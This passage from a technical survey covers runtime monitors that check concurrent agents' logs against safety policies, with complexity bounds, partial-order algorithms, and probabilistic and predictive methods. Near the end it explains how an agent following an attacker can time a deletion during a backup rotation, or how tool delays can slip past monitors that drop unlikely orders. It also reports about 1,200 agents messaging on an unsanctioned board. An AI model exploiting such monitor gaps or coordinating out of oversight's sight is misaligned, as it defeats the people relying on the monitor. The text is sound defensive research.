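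In general, the separators prevent an agent from contributing events from more than one row to the same block. The agents can otherwise run at any relative speed, so some interleaving lines up any combination of rows. An interleaving with the block therefore exists exactly when the search problem has a solution. The translation makes the run only k(d + 1) times as long as the lists, where d is the number of columns, so a monitor that took time nᵅ⁻ᵋ, for some ε greater than zero, would solve orthogonal vectors faster than researchers believe possible.

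That belief depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which concerns satisfiability, the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. With v variables there are 2ᵛ combinations, and SETH is, roughly, the conjecture that no algorithm can do substantially better than trying them all if the formula's clauses are allowed to be long enough. Ang and Mathur state it for clauses of three terms, where faster algorithms are known. This mistake doesn't affect their result, because the established link to orthogonal vectors uses the standard version with longer clauses. SETH is widely used but unproven, and it is a stronger assumption than the better-known P ≠ NP.

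The lower bound also depends on a policy designed to be difficult, so it doesn't show that checking the backup policy takes nᵅ steps. Ang and Mathur identify a class of policies that a monitor can check in linear time, but an engineer who wants a single monitor for arbitrary policies can't count on linear time.

### Separate logs and hidden choices

Checking logs against a model of the whole system can be hard even when the logs are very short. *Dealing with observability in interaction-based Offline Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Mahe, Bannour and colleagues, 2022) uses interaction models, which resemble diagrams of who sends which message to whom. A model can contain sequences, loops, parallel parts and alternatives. Each component keeps its own log, with no common clock, and some logs may stop early. The monitor must check whether the logs could be the beginnings of local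 logs from a run the model allows.

Mahe and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard. If an algorithm could always solve it in polynomial time, satisfiability and thousands of related problems could also be solved in polynomial time, which most computer scientists consider impossible. The proof turns any formula whose clauses have three terms each into a set of logs and a model. Each clause gets one component, whose log contains a single event, the receipt of a message. The model contains one alternative for each variable, with a "true" branch and a "false" branch. Each branch delivers a message to every component whose clause that value satisfies.

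In terms of agents, an unlogged coordinator makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, each of which notifies certain agents. Every agent's log shows one notification. The monitor has to find decisions that notify every agent at least once, which are exactly the values that make every clause true. The decisions may notify an agent more than once, because the agent's log may have stopped after the first notification.

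The same group's earlier paper, *A small-step approach to multi-trace checking against interactions* (2020), proves hardness for complete logs. With complete logs, each agent must receive exactly one notification, so the proof uses a variant of satisfiability in which exactly one term in each clause is true. Its example has the clauses "v₁ or not v₂ or v₄" and "v₁ or v₃ or not v₄", one for each agent. If the logs may have stopped early, setting v₁ to true explains both logs. If they are complete, v₁ cannot be true, because it notifies both agents and either value of v₄ then notifies one of them again. Setting v₁ to false and the other three variables to true notifies each agent exactly once.

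The difficulty here comes from the choices that are missing from the logs, not from the length of the logs, since each agent has recorded only one event. With 50 unlogged choices there are more than 10¹⁵ combinations, and a monitor may have to rule out nearly all of them before it can report that the logs don't fit the model.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so many practical logs may still be easy to check. Mahe and colleagues implemented their method in a tool called HIBOU, which uses rules to skip parts of the search, and tested it on four examples from the literature, including a protocol for buying books. It recognised valid partial logs and detected altered ones that no longer fitted the model. A later paper on the same approach, *Efficient Interaction-Based Offline Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems with Lifeline Removal* (2024), repeats the hardness proof and also calls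 for additional techniques to reduce the average amount of computation.

### Few agents or many

Ang and Mathur's upper bound of nᵅ is polynomial in n because both α and the policy automaton stay fixed while the run gets longer. This is compatible with Mahe and colleagues' NP-hardness proof, even though NP-hard problems probably have no polynomial algorithm, because in that proof every additional clause adds another agent and every additional variable adds another choice to the model.

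In the coordinator example, the amount of computation depends heavily on the number of agents. A monitor can go through the decisions one at a time and store only the sets of agents that could have been notified so far. With k agents, there can be up to 2ᵏ such sets after each decision. Three agents give at most eight, so even a thousand decisions are easy to check, but the method becomes infeasible as k grows.

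*The Complexity of Dynamic Data Race Prediction* (Mathur, Pavlogiannis and Viswanathan, 2020) shows the same pattern within a single problem. A data race occurs when two threads can access the same item at the same time and at least one of them writes to it. The problem is to determine whether a recorded run without a race could have had one under different timing. For k threads and n recorded events, the paper's algorithm takes time of order k·n²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, so the exponent of n is 2 for two threads, 4 for three and 18 for ten. If k can grow with the input, the problem is NP-hard.

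Mathur and colleagues also prove that race prediction is W[1]-hard in the number of threads, k. This makes it unlikely that any algorithm can solve it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where f is any function of k and c is a constant that doesn't depend on k. An algorithm of this kind that took 2ᵏ·n² steps, for example, would be exponential in the number of threads but manageable for long runs with ten threads. For a thousand events, it would take about a billion steps, whereas one that took nᵏ steps would take 10³⁰.

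Race prediction considers more orders than Ang and Mathur's problem, which covers only those reachable by swapping independent events. If two threads use a lock one after the other, these swaps never change which thread had it first, but a different schedule could. Ang and Mathur (2024) note in *Predictive Monitoring with Strong Trace Prefixes* that searching all the schedules the program could have followed quickly becomes intractable, even for very simple bugs. A monitor for agents faces this larger search if its logs show that two agents used a lock but not which one had it first.

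Logs of shared data can be just as difficult to check. Suppose every agent records its own reads and writes, and the log shows which write each read returned, but nothing else about the order. Deciding whether any interleaving fits these records is NP-hard, and Mathur and colleagues prove that it is also W[1]-hard. The vector clocks on files and databases described earlier avoid this search because they record the order of accesses as they happen.

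Race prediction can be much faster if the agents share data in certain patterns. Mathur and colleagues draw a line between two threads if they access the same item and at least one access is a write or the acquisition of a lock. If the lines form no loops, race prediction takes little more than quadratic time in n, however many threads there are. There are no loops if one coordinator shares a separate file with each worker. If the workers also write to a common database, lines connect every worker to all the others. This creates loops, so the faster method no longer applies.

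METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. If each of 1,200 agents produces one event, and nothing orders those events, there are 2¹²⁰⁰ consistent cuts, a number with 362 digits. That is too many to visit, even with a faster computer or a method that stores only part of a level. If the log recorded the complete order of the same 1,200 events, there would be 1,201 cuts.

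## When most orders need not be explored

A monitor can often reach the right verdict without visiting every consistent cut, because many interleavings differ only in ways irrelevant to the policy. In the backup example, three of the six interleavings are enough, one each with the deletion d before, during and after the rotation.

### Swapping independent events

The idea that adjacent events may swap places if they are independent comes from the computer scientist Antoni Mazurkiewicz's theory of concurrency. In Ang and Mathur's model of concurrent programs, events of different threads are independent unless they use the same lock, or access the same item and at least one of them writes to it. For agents, the items would include files and databases, and sending a message and receiving it would also be dependent. Two traces are trace equivalent if repeatedly swapping adjacent independent events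 turns one into the other.

Swaps can produce all the orders that keep dependent events in their original sequence, and no others. If the dependences capture all the ordering information available to the monitor, the traces equivalent to the log are exactly the interleavings.

An engineer can test in advance whether a policy gives the same verdict on every order that fits the evidence. For every state of the policy automaton and every pair of independent events x and y, the test compares the state reached by xy with the state reached by yx. If the two always match, swapping two adjacent independent events can't change the final state, so a series of such swaps can't either. The monitor can then process the events in any one order that fits the evidence.

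A policy that caps total deletions at ten passes this test because its automaton counts only deletions, so swapping two events leaves the count unchanged. For 1,200 agents with one unordered event each, the monitor takes 1,200 steps instead of visiting 2¹²⁰⁰ cuts. The rotation policy fails the test because, from the idle state, dr leads to the rotating state and rd leads to the violated state.

With the cap, the order still determines which agent broke the rule. If two agents make six deletions each, the breach is certain, but either could have made the eleventh deletion.

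### Conditions on the joint state

Some conditions on the agents' joint state can also be checked by examining only one order. Sen and Garg, in *Detecting Temporal Logic Predicates on the Happened-Before Model*, call a condition observer-independent if it definitely held whenever it possibly held. "Agent 1 or agent 2 has lost its connection" is an example. Every possible order takes each agent through all of its own states, so if agent 1 lost its connection, every order includes that moment.

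Observer-independence is of limited help to a safety monitor, which has to establish whether a condition stayed true throughout. Any condition that is true at the start is observer-independent, because every interleaving begins there. Sen and Garg prove that, for observer-independent conditions in general, deciding whether at least one interleaving keeps the condition true throughout is NP-complete. Deciding whether all of them do is co-NP-complete, which is about equally hard.

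They give fast algorithms for another class, called linear conditions. A condition is linear if, whenever it holds at two consistent cuts, it also holds at their intersection, the largest cut contained in both. Suppose one agent makes all the backups, nine others delete data, and the policy is that deletions must never outnumber finished backups. This condition is linear because the intersection takes the smaller count for each agent. It has as many backups as the cut with fewer backups, and no more deletions than that cut, so deletions still don't outnumber backups.

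To find out whether a linear condition stays true in every interleaving, the monitor needs to check only the final cut and, for each event, the largest cut that excludes it. Every other cut is an intersection of these. With ten agents, ten events per agent and no messages, the monitor checks 101 cuts instead of 26 billion.

To find out whether at least one interleaving keeps the condition true, the algorithm starts at the final cut and removes one event at a time, always moving to a cut where the condition holds. Sen and Garg prove that when several such cuts are available, the algorithm can pick any of them, so it never has to backtrack. The running time is proportional to the number of agents multiplied by the number of events.

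Together, the two algorithms are enough to choose between "kept", "broken" and "undecided".

### Following one path through the lattice

Partial-order methods come from model checking, which searches a system's possible states for errors. They avoid exploring several orders of independent steps when one representative order gives the same answer. Stoller, Unnikrishnan and Liu apply this idea to *possibly* and *definitely* in *Efficient Detection of Global Properties in Distributed Systems Using Partial-Order Methods*.

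Suppose the log records the start s and end f of agent 1's deletion as separate events, and the monitor is looking for a cut at which agent 1 is deleting while agent 2 is rotating backups. At the empty cut, neither agent has started. The condition can't become true until agent 2 starts its rotation, so the search can take r next and ignore the paths that begin with c. Agent 1 must also start deleting, so the search then takes c and s. The condition is now true, and the search has visited four of the twelve cuts.

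At each cut, the search picks a part of the condition that is false and advances only the agents that could make it true. If one of those agents' next event depends on a message that hasn't been sent, the search first advances the agents it is waiting for. Stoller and colleagues call the selected events a persistent set, and prove that a search limited to them can't miss a cut where the condition holds.

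For a condition that combines one requirement per agent, checking either *possibly* or *definitely* takes time of order N²S, where N is the number of agents and S is the largest number of states any one agent passes through. For ten agents with ten events each, S is 11 and N²S is 1,100. The method for *possibly* was more than 700 times faster than a search without it in one example and more than 70 times faster in another. That method accepts any condition on the joint state, but in the worst case it may be no faster than Cooper and Marzullo's. The method for *definitely* works only for combinations of single-agent requirements.

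Checking the rotation policy for two agents therefore takes little computation if the start and end of each deletion are recorded. The agents kept the policy if an overlap was impossible and broke it if an overlap was definite. This version is slightly stricter than the original because the whole call must fall outside the rotation, not just the moment it takes effect. With more agents, the monitor can test each pair of a deleting agent and a rotating agent for a possible breach. Testing by pairs may miss a definite breach, because every interleaving could contain a breach but not always by the same pair.

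### Storing the partial order

Another approach, used in fault diagnosis, is to store the partial order instead of the cuts it allows. The monitor builds a graph called an unfolding, which links each event to the conditions it needs and those it produces. One event precedes another only if it produced a condition the other needed, directly or through a chain of events. The graph branches where two events compete for the same condition, since only one of them can happen. A possible explanation of the logs is a set of events that includes every event's causes, contains no competing events and matches what the monitor observed.

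An unfolding of the earlier example, ten timed-out calls with 1,024 joint states, needs only 20 branches, two per call. Unlike ten separate state sets, it can also rule out two agents holding the same lock, because both attempts to acquire the lock need the condition "lock free" and no explanation can include both. The monitor still has to determine whether some combination of branches breaks the policy, which can require an exponential search.

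### Looking for short patterns

For policies that do depend on the order, Ang and Mathur rely on the fact that many concurrency bugs involve only a few events. A pattern is a list of events that must occur in a given order, with anything allowed before, between and after them. A breach of the rotation policy during a single rotation is the pattern r…d…e. Their algorithm, PatternTrack, checks whether any trace equivalent to the log contains a given pattern. Its running time is proportional to the length of the log, and its memory use is constant. It can also check a finite list of alternative patterns.

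Suppose the monitor picks one r, one d and one e from the log. Some interleaving puts them in the order r, d, e unless the causal order puts one of the three pairs in the reverse order. Checking pairs is enough because any contradiction would form a loop of forward steps through the pattern and causal chains between the chosen events. To return to its start, the loop must include a causal chain from a later event in the pattern to an earlier one, and that pair is enough to rule out the order.

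A long log may contain an enormous number of such triples, but the monitor can keep only the latest suitable events and discard the earlier ones. Suppose agent 1 has made two deletions, and a rotation start r arrives that would have to come before one of them. The second deletion is unsuitable only if it causally precedes r. In that case the first does too, so the first is never suitable when the second isn't.

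The monitor keeps one record for each order in which some or all of the pattern's events could have arrived. That makes 15 records for three different events and 325 for five, however long the log is. Each record contains the vector clocks of its events. Memory use is constant only if the number of agents and the kinds of event are fixed. Each clock comparison also takes longer with more agents.

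If the log of the backup example is cdre and the agents exchanged no messages, the monitor first stores d. When r arrives, the monitor can place it before d, as the pattern requires, because d doesn't causally precede r. When e arrives, it completes the pattern, so a breach is possible. If agent 2 had started the rotation only after hearing about the deletion, the monitor would have rejected the combination of d and r.

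A successful match shows only that a breach is possible. To show that it is definite, the monitor would also have to establish that no interleaving avoids the pattern, and the traces that avoid a pattern can't generally be described by a finite list of patterns. PatternTrack can therefore separate "kept" from "possibly broken", but it can't determine whether a possible breach is "undecided" or "broken".

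Ang and Mathur first tested PatternTrack on logs from five open-source Java projects. No log contained a violation in its recorded order. For each log, PatternTrack took 23 to 168 milliseconds to find an equivalent order with a violation. In the charting library JFreeChart, for example, one thread could add a subtitle to a list while another was still going through it, which can cause a runtime error. Another of the five rules forbids adding an item to a collection while a bulk addition is in progress, so it has the same shape as r…d…e.

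They then ran it on 33 logs of about 1,000 to 739 million events each, using random patterns of three or five events. The average time ranged from about 30 seconds to just over two minutes, depending on the pattern, but one search took 51 minutes. The older algorithm, which computes a set of automaton states for every cut, exceeded 256 gigabytes of memory or three hours in most tests.

The most relevant result for large groups of agents comes from a log with 501 threads and 25,000 events. PatternTrack took less than 0.2 seconds for each of ten patterns, while the older algorithm reached the three-hour limit every time. Both programs stop at the first match, so some of their times are shorter than a full check would take. PatternTrack spent 0.07 seconds on a log of 509 million events, presumably because it found a match near the beginning. A run that complies with the policy has no match,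 so the monitor has to process all of it.

### When rotations repeat

The pattern r…d…e gives false alarms when there is more than one rotation. The trace redre is safe because the deletion happens between the two rotations, but it matches because it contains an r, then a d, then an e. The pattern cannot require that the r and the e belong to the same rotation.

No finite list of patterns can define which traces violate the rotation policy. Once a trace contains a pattern, adding events can't remove it, but adding an e and an r to the unsafe trace rde can produce the safe trace redre.

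Numbering the rotations avoids the false alarm. The monitor then looks for r₁…d…e₁, r₂…d…e₂ and so on. If only agent 2 rotates backups, a deletion could have happened during rotation i unless d → rᵢ or eᵢ → d. The monitor can test this with two clock comparisons, but every new rotation adds a pattern, so memory use is no longer constant.

Constant memory is still possible with a different kind of rule. In *Predictive Monitoring with Strong Trace Prefixes*, Ang and Mathur note that it is enough for every star-connected regular language. Such a language has a description in which no repeated part contains groups of events that are independent of each other. A breach of the rotation policy is an r followed by a d with no e in between. If the two agents share nothing, a description can list their events separately within each stretch: any events of agent 1, any of agent 2, then r, any of agent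 1, any of agent 2 except e, then d, any of agent 1, and any of agent 2. Each repeated part contains only one agent's events, so the rule is star-connected.

### Limiting the reorderings instead

*Parametrizing Reads-From Equivalence for Predictive Monitoring* (Farzan and Mathur, 2026) takes a different approach, which works for every regular policy but considers only some of the orders. It starts from reads-from equivalence, which allows more orders than trace equivalence does. Two traces are reads-from equivalent if each agent's own events are in the same order and each read gets its value from the same write in both traces. Suppose agent 1 writes to a file and reads it back, and agent 2 then does the same with the same file. Both of agent 2's steps could have come first, but no series of swaps can show this, because swaps cannot reverse the order of the two writes.

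Farzan and Mathur prove that no method covering at least all trace-equivalent orders can check every regular policy in constant memory. Therefore, no equivalence between trace equivalence and reads-from equivalence can solve the problem. This doesn't contradict the results for patterns and star-connected languages, because the proof concerns methods that must work for every regular policy.

They instead limit how much the log can be reordered. A k-sliced reordering divides the log's events into k + 1 groups, called slices, and places the slices one after another. Events within a slice keep their order from the log, and the result must be reads-from equivalent to the log.

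Cutting the log cdre once, into the slices cr and de, gives crde, which breaks the rotation policy. One cut can also produce cred, rcde and recd. The order rced needs two cuts, one between r and c and one between e and d, because the log has each of those pairs in the opposite order. The slices are then r, ce and d. As k increases, the method covers more orders, and with no limit on k it covers every order that is reads-from equivalent to the log.

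For any fixed k and any regular policy, the memory needed doesn't grow with the log, because the monitor can run one copy of the policy automaton for each slice. It guesses the state in which each slice begins, assigns each new event to a slice, and finally checks that every slice ends in the state it guessed for the start of the next. It also has to reject assignments that reverse an agent's own events or change what a read returns. The number of possible guesses depends on k and the policy, but not on the number of events.

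If the monitor finds a violation, a breach is possible. If it finds none, the policy may still have been broken, because the real order may need more slices than k allows. JMPaX's limited window has the same weakness. The method is therefore better suited to finding possible breaches than to authorising an irreversible action.

### Forks, joins and SafePar

A monitor can avoid considering interleavings if the policy concerns the structure of a task. *SafePar* (Grewal, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) monitors cloud applications made of many small services that call one another. A service may call several others in parallel and wait for all of them before continuing. A fork is the point where the parallel branches begin, and a join is the point where they have all finished.

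One of their example policies requires a database deletion to be logged first and then approved by at least two reviewers working in parallel. The reviewers can reply in any order. At the fork, the monitor starts one sub-automaton for each branch, and each reads only the events of its own branch. At the join, the monitor counts how many sub-automata ended in each state and uses these counts to choose the next state of the main automaton. For ten branches of ten events each, it tracks ten sub-automata instead of 26 billion cuts.

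Grewal and colleagues also write a policy for an AI agent that plans before it acts. The agent may make up to k planning calls in parallel. It may start up to l execution calls only after all the planning calls have finished. Within each execution call, a safety check must come before every action. The policy compiles to an automaton with 17 states, so the current state fits in five bits. The monitor attaches these bits to the messages between services, and the services don't have to change.

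With 200 concurrent requests, this policy added an average of 0.73 milliseconds to each request. Across 16 tests of various policies, the average delay ranged from 0.14 to 1.26 milliseconds. In a separate test with one policy and artificial applications of different sizes, the delay stayed below 10 milliseconds for about 100 calls and below 25 milliseconds for the largest applications. It was generally lower when the calls ran in parallel, because the monitor's work on different branches overlapped.

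These delays would hardly be noticeable in a system that waits for a language model. However, the agent policy was tested on a hospital application, so the test measures the monitor's overhead but not how well the policy fits real agents. The prototype only logs violations, although Grewal and colleagues say it could be extended to block requests.

The approach relies on the researchers' claim that most safety properties of interest don't depend on how events from different branches are interleaved. They support this with examples, such as limits on parallel writes, a required number of approvals, and phases that must follow one another, but they don't survey the policies that organisations use. The examples can't test the claim either, because the policy language can't relate the order of events in one branch to the order in another.

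Ang and Mathur's five Java rules are evidence against this claim. All five depend on how the steps of different threads interleave, and four come from existing specifications of Java's standard library. This sample is also small and selective, since Ang and Mathur were looking for concurrency errors. The claim seems plausible for policies about permissions, approvals and phases of work, but much less plausible for policies about files, databases and other resources that several agents change at once.

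The rotation policy belongs to the second group. SafePar can't express "no deletion during a rotation" when the deletion and the rotation are in separate branches, but it can forbid rotations in parallel blocks. That stricter rule would prevent the dangerous overlap within one task. It would also reject cdre, in which the deletion ended before the rotation began.

The rule would give no protection if the deletion and the rotation came from two separate user requests, because the monitor's state travels with a single request. It would also be hard to apply to agents that exchange messages mid-task or keep running after the agent that started them has moved on, because their events don't form neat forks and joins.

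## Attaching probabilities to the possible states

A monitor may return "undecided" when a breach would require an unusual coincidence, or when a breach is by far the most likely explanation of the log. If the monitor attaches a probability to each possible state, an operator can investigate the most likely breaches first. The monitor might also save work by no longer tracking very unlikely states, although the risk of doing so is easy to underestimate.

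### Forward filtering

The standard method uses a hidden Markov model. The system moves between states at random, and the monitor receives only observations that depend on the current state. The model specifies P(s, s′), the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and O(s′, z), the probability that s′ produces the observation z. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current one.

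The monitor keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. When z arrives, forward filtering computes the new belief

b′(s′) = O(s′, z) × ( Σ b(s) P(s, s′) over all states s ) / N,

where N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is the update rule for state sets with a weight on each transition.

Suppose the server completes 80% of requests like the backup request that timed out. The belief is then 0.8 that the backup is stored and 0.2 that it is absent. Agent 1 deletes the old data, which is a breach if the backup is absent, so the probability of a breach is 0.2. A later check returns "missing". The check always returns this result when the backup is absent, but stale data also causes it 10% of the time when the backup is stored. The weights are therefore 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for absent and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for stored, and the probability of a breach rises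 to 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 0.71. A plain state set would contain the same two states before and after the check.

### The weights need a reason

The 80% in this example could come from the server's records. A probability for the order of two agents' events is harder to find. The table gives two ways to weight the six interleavings of the backup rotation example.

| Interleaving | All orders equally likely | Next agent chosen at random | Policy |
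|---|---|---|---|
| cdre | 1/6 | 1/4 | kept |
| crde | 1/6 | 1/8 | broken |
| cred | 1/6 | 1/8 | kept |
| rcde | 1/6 | 1/8 | broken |
| rced | 1/6 | 1/8 | kept |
| recd | 1/6 | 1/4 | kept |

If all orders are equally likely, the probability of a breach is 1/3. The other column assumes that a fair coin picks the next agent while both have events left. The order cdre takes two tosses, because agent 1 has finished after d, and crde takes three, so cdre is twice as likely as crde. Under this assumption, the probability of a breach is 1/4. If instead the rotation lasts one hour and the deletion is equally likely to happen at any moment of the day, the probability is 1/24. The four events in the log are not evidence for any one of these assumptions over the others.

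Once an engineer has justified the weights, the monitor can compute the result on the lattice of consistent cuts without listing the interleavings. If the orders are equally likely, it counts the paths that lead to each automaton state at each cut. At the cut (2, 1), one path leads to rotating and two lead to violated. At (1, 2), three paths lead to idle. Two of the six paths to the final cut therefore end in violated. Methods that check only one representative order can't supply these counts.

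### Estimating the order from past logs

Researchers in process mining, which analyses the event logs of organisations, estimate these probabilities from earlier runs. Hospital staff, for example, may record all their work at the end of a shift, so several treatments are logged with the same time. *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking* (Van der Aa, Leopold and Weidlich, 2020) compares three ways to estimate which order is most likely, using the parts of the log where the order is known.

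Suppose there are 100 earlier runs of the backup example with a reliable order, 50 of them cdre and 50 recd. The estimators give different results:

- The trace equivalence model uses the frequency of each complete sequence. It gives cdre and recd a probability of 1/2 each, so the probability of a breach is 0.
- The 2-gram model multiplies the frequencies with which each event directly followed the one before it. Event r never directly followed c, and c never directly followed r, so crde and rcde again get 0.
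- The weak order model multiplies the frequencies with which one event came at any point before another. Each of agent 1's events came before each of agent 2's in half the runs, so all six orders get the same weight. The probability of a breach is 1/3, even though no earlier deletion fell within a rotation.

None of these figures is safe to use without further evidence. A zero means only that the order didn't occur in 100 runs, and the 1/3 comes from treating pairs of events as independent when they are not.

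The estimators still performed much better than equal weights. Van der Aa and colleagues measured how well each run conformed to a process model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared the estimated scores with the true ones. Across logs simulated from 500 process models, the root-mean-square error was 0.032 for the 2-gram model, 0.038 for weak order and 0.042 for trace equivalence, compared with 0.078 for equal weights. On a real log of traffic fines, the error fell from 0.182 with equal weights to 0.011. The best estimator varied between logs. On one real log, the 2-gram model had an error of 0.088 and the weak order model 0.210, but on another the weak order model did best.

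The simulated logs are the stronger evidence because the simulator recorded the true order before the researchers removed the seconds from the timestamps. For the real logs, van der Aa and colleagues treated the file's order of events as the true order, which may be wrong for events with the same timestamp. They also warn against using the rule being checked to estimate the order, because that would favour orders that comply with it.

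### When only some choices have probabilities

Engineers can often justify probabilities for some parts of a system but not for others. Suppose a deletion request times out, requests that time out still take effect 80% of the time, and nothing is known about how the agents' events interleave. The probability of a breach is 0.8 if the deletion would have happened during the rotation and 0 otherwise. A conservative monitor reports the maximum, 0.8, without assigning a probability to the order.

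*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) studies this combination in general. In a Markov decision process, a state can offer several choices, and each choice leads to possible next states with known probabilities. A scheduler is any rule for making the choices. The monitor has to find the highest risk that any scheduler could produce, given the observations.

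Forward filtering now has to track many beliefs, because different schedulers give the same states different probabilities. Junges and colleagues prove that the number of beliefs can grow exponentially. In their construction, the system enters one of n components with equal probability, and a hidden choice then puts it in that component's high or low state. Each belief assigns probability 1/n to either the high or the low state of every component, so there are 2ⁿ possible beliefs. With 20 components, the model has 41 states and the monitor has 1,048,576 beliefs to track, whereas storing only the set of possible states would take 41 bits.

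A geometric reduction removes some beliefs without changing the result. Suppose three beliefs assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to the state "stored" and the rest to "absent". The middle belief is an equal mixture of the other two, so its risk lies between theirs. It remains a mixture of them after every later update, though perhaps not an equal one, so it can never become the riskiest and the monitor can delete it. With more states, beliefs are points in a space with more dimensions, and the monitor keeps only the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains them all. This removes nothing in the construction with 2ⁿ beliefs, because every belief there is a corner.

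The alternative avoids storing beliefs by using conditional reachability, the probability of reaching one state given that some other condition holds. The monitor makes a copy of the model's states for each observation in the trace and links each copy to the next. Each state in the last copy leads to a "danger" state with a probability equal to its risk. The monitor then computes the highest probability of reaching danger, given that the run matches the observations. Junges and colleagues impose this condition by sending every run that fails to match back to the start. The computation takes polynomial time, but the model grows with the length of the trace.

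They tested both approaches on simulated planes and robots, with 50 traces per test. A monitor failed on a trace if it took more than a second to respond to an observation. The table shows how many traces each method completed up to 500 observations. The last two columns show results from different algorithms for solving the unrolled model.

| Test | Filtering, all beliefs | Filtering, corners only | Unrolling, policy iteration | Unrolling, value iteration |
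|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing plane, simple sensor | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Landing plane, two-state sensor, smaller model | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Landing plane, two-state sensor, larger model | 0 | 0 | 11 | 50 |
| Recharging robot, simple sensor | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Recharging robot, two-state sensor | 0 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Robot avoiding another with a hidden goal | 2 | 50 | 45 | 43 |
| Robot with limited view, 5 × 5 grid | 13 | 25 | 50 | 47 |
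| Robot with limited view, 6 × 6 grid | 0 | 1 | 49 | 35 |

Filtering is impractical without the geometric reduction. With the reduction, it works well when few states fit the observations, even if the model is large. It completed every trace for the robot with the hidden goal, whose model has 377,101 states, but only one trace on the 6 × 6 grid, whose model has 2,161 states.

Unrolling is more reliable, but the loops back to the start can make the calculation very slow when the observations are unlikely. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, remove the loops by testing one risk threshold λ at a time. The risk exceeds λ exactly when some scheduler makes

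P(danger and observations) − λ × P(observations)

greater than zero. Suppose one scheduler gives these two probabilities as 0.1 and 0.5, a risk of 0.2, and another gives 0.06 and 0.1, a risk of 0.6. For λ = 0.5, the difference is −0.15 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so the risk exceeds 0.5. Each test takes linear time on a model without loops, such as a trace unrolled step by step. By halving the interval that contains the answer, nine tests find the risk to within 0.001. Češka and colleagues report speed-ups of up to several orders of magnitude over the older method.

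The same method also works when an engineer knows the probabilities only roughly. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each transition probability with a range and reports the highest risk that any values in the ranges allow. If the server completes between 60% and 90% of timed-out requests, the probability of a breach after the check returns "missing" is between 0.53 and 0.87, so the monitor reports 0.87. The monitor never underestimates the risk if the rest of the model is correct and the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

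### Predicting violations with ProbGuard

ProbGuard applies probabilities to language-model agents, but it predicts future violations instead of resolving uncertainty about the past. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An engineer chooses a few true-or-false conditions, such as "stove on" and "agent in kitchen", and each combination of values becomes a state. ProbGuard counts the transitions between these states in recorded runs and uses their frequencies as probabilities. During a new run, it computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

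The household tests used GPT-4o-mini in a simulator, with 30 recorded runs per task. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

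Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten. Warnings preserved much more of its usefulness.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard predicted violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance and raised no false alarms in safe runs, although one warning came only 0.01 seconds before the violation. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, where the false-alarm rate was 100%, so it isn't evidence that ProbGuard can usefully predict violations that far ahead.

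Thirty runs are also too few to guarantee accurate probabilities. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to estimate the probabilities to within 0.1 of their true values with 95% confidence. Even that guarantee assumes that the chosen states contain everything relevant to the agent's future behaviour.

ProbGuard's model takes a single sequence of states as input, with no separate agents or causal order, so it doesn't represent concurrent events. An engineer could add conditions such as "rotation running", but someone would still have to order the two agents' events correctly first. If the merged log is wrong, ProbGuard may learn the wrong frequencies and start its prediction from the wrong state. One possible remedy is to predict from every state in the monitor's state set and use the lowest probability of staying safe,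 but the model would still have to be learned from logs with a reliable order.

### Dropping unlikely branches

Checking only the most likely orders can save a lot of time. Van der Aa and colleagues start with the most likely order and stop once the estimated error is small enough, assuming that the unchecked orders conform about as well as the checked ones. On one log, this reduced the running time from 238 to 124 minutes with no measurable loss of accuracy. The assumption is reasonable for an average score, but a safety breach may occur only in the unchecked orders.

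Dropping an unlikely state can also make later probabilities badly wrong. Suppose the belief is 0.99 for stored and 0.01 for absent, and the monitor drops absent. A check then returns "missing", which happens only once in a thousand checks when the backup exists. Forward filtering on the full belief would now give absent a probability of 0.91, but the monitor that dropped it still gives it 0. Junges and colleagues show that the error such pruning can cause in the computed risk has no general bound.

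A monitor can at least track how much error dropping states could cause if it records the total weight it has dropped and does not rescale the remaining weights. In this example, the dropped weight is 0.01 and the remaining weight after the check is 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099. The dropped state could therefore account for up to 91% of the total, so the monitor should not report the backup as safe.

This bound is only as accurate as the probabilities behind it, and those describe how often an order occurs when nobody is trying to cause it. Suppose deletions have occurred during a rotation in one run out of a thousand, and the monitor ignores that order. If an agent following an attacker's instructions can read the rotation's status, it can wait for the rotation to start and then delete the data, so that the order occurs every time. An attacker may only need to control delays. The effects in Khan's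 ToolNode test occurred in order of delay, so anyone who could slow down one tool could influence which effect came first.

When an agent or attacker can influence the order of events, a monitor should not assign probabilities to the possible orders and should consider the worst case. Even the frequency of timeouts is reliable only while nobody can overload the server on purpose. The monitor can still use past frequencies to rank alarms, provided it keeps the unlikely branches.

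## How monitors for language-model agents treat event order

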